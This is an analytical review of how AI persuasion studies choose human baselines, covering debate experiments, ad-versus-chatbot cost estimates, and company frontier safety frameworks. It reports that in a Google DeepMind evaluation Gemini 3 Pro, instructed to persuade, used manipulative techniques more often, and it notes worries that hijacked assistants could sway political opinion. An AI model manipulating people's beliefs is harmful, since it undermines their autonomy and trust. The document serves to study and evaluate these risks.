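Comparing a chatbot with an ad tests it against the finished work of people who choose, script and film a message for a real campaign, which a comparison with crowdworkers' messages can't do. An ad is a less useful measure of human skill in conversation, because a video can't answer a viewer's doubts and lasts a minute at most, whereas the chatbots exchanged a median of seven turns with each participant. The result suggests that a campaign might do better with a chatbot than with an ad, provided people would talk to it, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is a better persuader than the people who made the ad.

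### Skilled and superhuman persuaders

To show that a model equals skilled persuaders, a study needs to compare it with skilled people doing the same task, with time to prepare and in a format they know. *This House Debates AI*, by Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, comes closer to this than most studies. The researchers criticize earlier work for testing models on single messages, against weak human baselines, or both. They ran 100 six-turn Oxford-style debates between Llama 3.1 405B and experienced debaters. Five independent raters chose the winner of each debate without knowing who the debaters were.

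*This House Debates AI* gives the model's win rate as 51.2%. That can't be a share of 100 debates, so it is presumably the share of the 500 individual verdicts that favored the model, which would be 256. If the raters judged independently, the margin of error is about 4 points. If the five raters of each debate always agreed, there would in effect be only 100 independent results, and the margin would be about 10 points. The actual margin is probably between the two, so Llama may have been somewhat better or worse at debating than the people it faced.

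The raters also scored the debaters on 11 qualities. Llama generally scored higher than people on presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most matters of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing the arguments were. An untrained opponent might not have exposed that difference, because a model can win on fluency against someone who can't find the weak point in its argument, whereas experienced debaters test whether the argument holds up against a competent reply.

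Raters' own opinions tended to move towards the side they had judged the winner, whether Llama or a person had argued it. This suggests some connection between winning a debate and changing minds, but raters may have picked the winner because they already found that side more appealing.

"Superhuman" is a stronger claim still. It means, at the least, that a model outperforms the best people in conditions that suit them. A model that can't beat crowdworkers in a fair test is hardly superhuman, but beating them isn't enough to establish the claim. The experiments by Hackenburg's group with champions and professionals provide much better evidence, but only about persuading strangers in text chats, and they can't rule out a rare debater who could match the models.

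### From an experiment to public opinion

Changing opinion in society also requires people to see the message, which researchers normally arrange by paying them. The 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues is unusual in estimating what this would cost outside an experiment. About a month after the first experiment, the video and the chatbot had each left support for the tuition policy about 5 points higher. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an ad's effect would remain if it ran on YouTube, and used the lowest answer, 1%. At $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents each, this gives:

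**cost per persuaded voter = $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100**

The researchers estimated a cost of $48 to $74 for chatbots, including the cost of recruiting people to chat. The chatbots' apparent advantage assumes that ads keep only 1% of their effect outside the experiment and chatbots keep all of theirs. The median expert expected ads to keep 14%, which would lower their cost to about $7. Ads become cheaper than chatbots once they keep slightly more than 2% of their effect. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may favor the chatbot.

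They also found that few people wanted to talk to the chatbot. They ran an ad on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with it, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the ad wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimate that the chatbot would win about 57,000 votes if half of American adults saw the ad and responded at the same rate. It is far easier to reach people with YouTube ads that they can't skip.

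Replacing the crowdworkers in a persuasion study with champion persuaders would not show how hard it is to get an audience outside the study. A claim about persuasion in society needs field experiments that count everyone who ignored the message, and ideally also measure whether the effect lasts when opponents respond. Getting an audience could also become easier. Chen and colleagues (2026) worry that someone could gain control of the AI assistants people already consult about politics, and would then not need to recruit an audience.

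### The case for a lay baseline

Crowdworkers are still a good comparison for some purposes. Ordinary people do most everyday persuasion, arguing with relatives, recommending products and commenting on the news without any training. Crowdworkers are the right comparison for the misuse that worried Bai's group, in which AI-written comments and letters pass for those of ordinary citizens. World champion debaters would be the wrong baseline for this misuse because they write very few such comments and letters.

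Some large influence operations have relied on routine labor. Russia's Internet Research Agency, for example, hired people in the 2010s to post comments and run fake accounts to a quota. A model that only matched the staff's persuasiveness would still be useful to such an operation if it cost less. The persuasiveness of such workers is poorly documented, so crowdworkers are a plausible but unproven stand-in for them.

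With crowdworkers, researchers can also draw a random or representative sample of adults and say whom the average describes. It is much harder to say what population 19 canvassers from one firm or 56 tournament debaters represent. Because crowdworkers are cheap to hire, researchers can recruit enough of them to measure the average well and repeat the test with each new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that human performance is a steadier reference point than the latest model's score.

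Crowdworkers provide a steady baseline only if the conditions stay the same. If workers get a flat fee in one study but bonuses and practice in the next, or if more of them start using chatbots, the baseline changes. For static messages, researchers can avoid this by reusing the same human texts, as Hackenburg's group did when comparing 24 models. They can't do this for live conversations, because the human persuader has to respond to each new person.

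### Why it is a poor gauge of severe risk

The case for using crowdworkers as the baseline is much weaker when judging severe risks. Someone planning serious harm can already hire capable people, so the danger a model adds depends on what it offers beyond them. It might be more persuasive than the best available professionals, or equally persuasive at a thousand times the volume. A match with crowdworkers doesn't show the first, and it provides no evidence about the second because researchers score each message or conversation separately.

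Companies have also set their thresholds for severe harm far above anything a lay baseline can measure. In the first version of its framework for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI reserved the "critical" level for content that could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, describes the level below it, "high", as roughly that of a "country-wide change agent". In tests by Hackenburg's group, random crowdworkers moved opinion by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale. A model several times as persuasive could still be far below both thresholds.

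Comparison with crowdworkers is also no longer much use as a warning sign. If every leading model is more persuasive than crowdworkers in conversation, the same result for a new model doesn't distinguish a dangerous system from an ordinary one.

Researchers also cannot assume that a result on one subject applies to another. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) summarizes nine studies by Google DeepMind with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered high-stakes areas such as investment decisions and the choice of dietary supplements, and success in one area did not predict success in another. The models were least effective on health. A tie with crowdworkers on school uniforms or space exploration is therefore weak evidence about how well a model could persuade someone to give up their savings.

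### What AI companies use instead

Google DeepMind still treats manipulation as a possible severe risk, but it doesn't measure its models against crowdworkers or any other human persuaders. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes an exploratory threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so cause additional severe harm compared with a baseline without generative AI.

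In practice, the human baseline has been a set of flashcards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people recruited through Prolific. Some chatted with a model that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. The researchers measured changes in belief, as well as willingness to donate money or sign a petition.

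Both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, significantly outperformed the cards on most measures. The difference between the two models was not significant, and Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the level that would trigger an alert. But Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often, and the result doesn't rule out that it is somewhat better at manipulation.

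Using flashcards instead of crowdworkers gives every participant the same material, removes the risk that crowdworkers secretly use a chatbot, and shows how much a conversation adds to the arguments themselves. But flashcards are an odd substitute for a world without generative AI, where a manipulator would use people. A model could easily be more persuasive than the cards without adding anything to what a competent fraudster can do. To estimate the additional harm, the company would also need to compare the model with people, preferably ones experienced in the kind of manipulation it is worried about.

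OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework* tracked persuasion as a severe risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. According to Chen and colleagues, the company's "medium" rating for its o1 model rested mainly on how persuasive raters thought its messages were, not on whether anyone changed their mind. OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating persuasion in April 2025, as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The revised framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz found the company's reasons unconvincing and argued that society could not defend itself against persuasion at the old "critical" level, even with advance warning.

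Companies also disagree about whether persuasion is a frontier risk. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among its seven risk areas.

### What a persuasion study should disclose

Persuasion research doesn't seem to have a reporting standard for human baselines. The closest guidance comes from other kinds of AI testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which draws on work on human baselines by Wei and colleagues (2025), calls for reporting the number of human participants, their qualifications and how researchers recruited them. It also calls for human results with a measure of uncertainty, and for any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. Describing participants only as "experts" isn't enough, because the word covers too many kinds of people. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and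 offer another comparison.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds that researchers should pilot a test and calibrate its baselines before running it. In the first Yale experiment, for example, Chen and colleagues chose a human video that had been highly persuasive in earlier research and ran four pilot studies to improve the chatbot's prompts, so both sides had a reasonable chance to do well.

Companies won't necessarily follow a standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on three leading models from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard. All three developers disclosed some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report.

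Adapted to persuasion, and with additions for the problems described in earlier sections, the guidance comes down to a short list:

- **The persuaders:** how many there were, where they came from, what relevant experience they had, and whether they agreed with the side they argued.
- **Their working conditions:** pay and bonuses, notice, practice, time limits and access to information.
- **Both sets of instructions:** the full text given to people and to the model, including any length limits, permission to deceive, and how many attempts each side had.
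- **Chatbot use:** what the rules were, how the researchers checked, and how many texts or conversations they removed.
- **Separate effects:** the result for people and for the model against a control group, not only the gap between them.
- **Uncertainty:** intervals that treat the persuaders as a sample, with the number of persuadees each one had.
- **The equivalence margin:** chosen in advance, if the researchers intend to claim that people and the model are equally persuasive.
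- **The comparison group's name:** "crowdworkers" or "untrained writers" in the title or abstract, where journalists will see it, instead of "humans".
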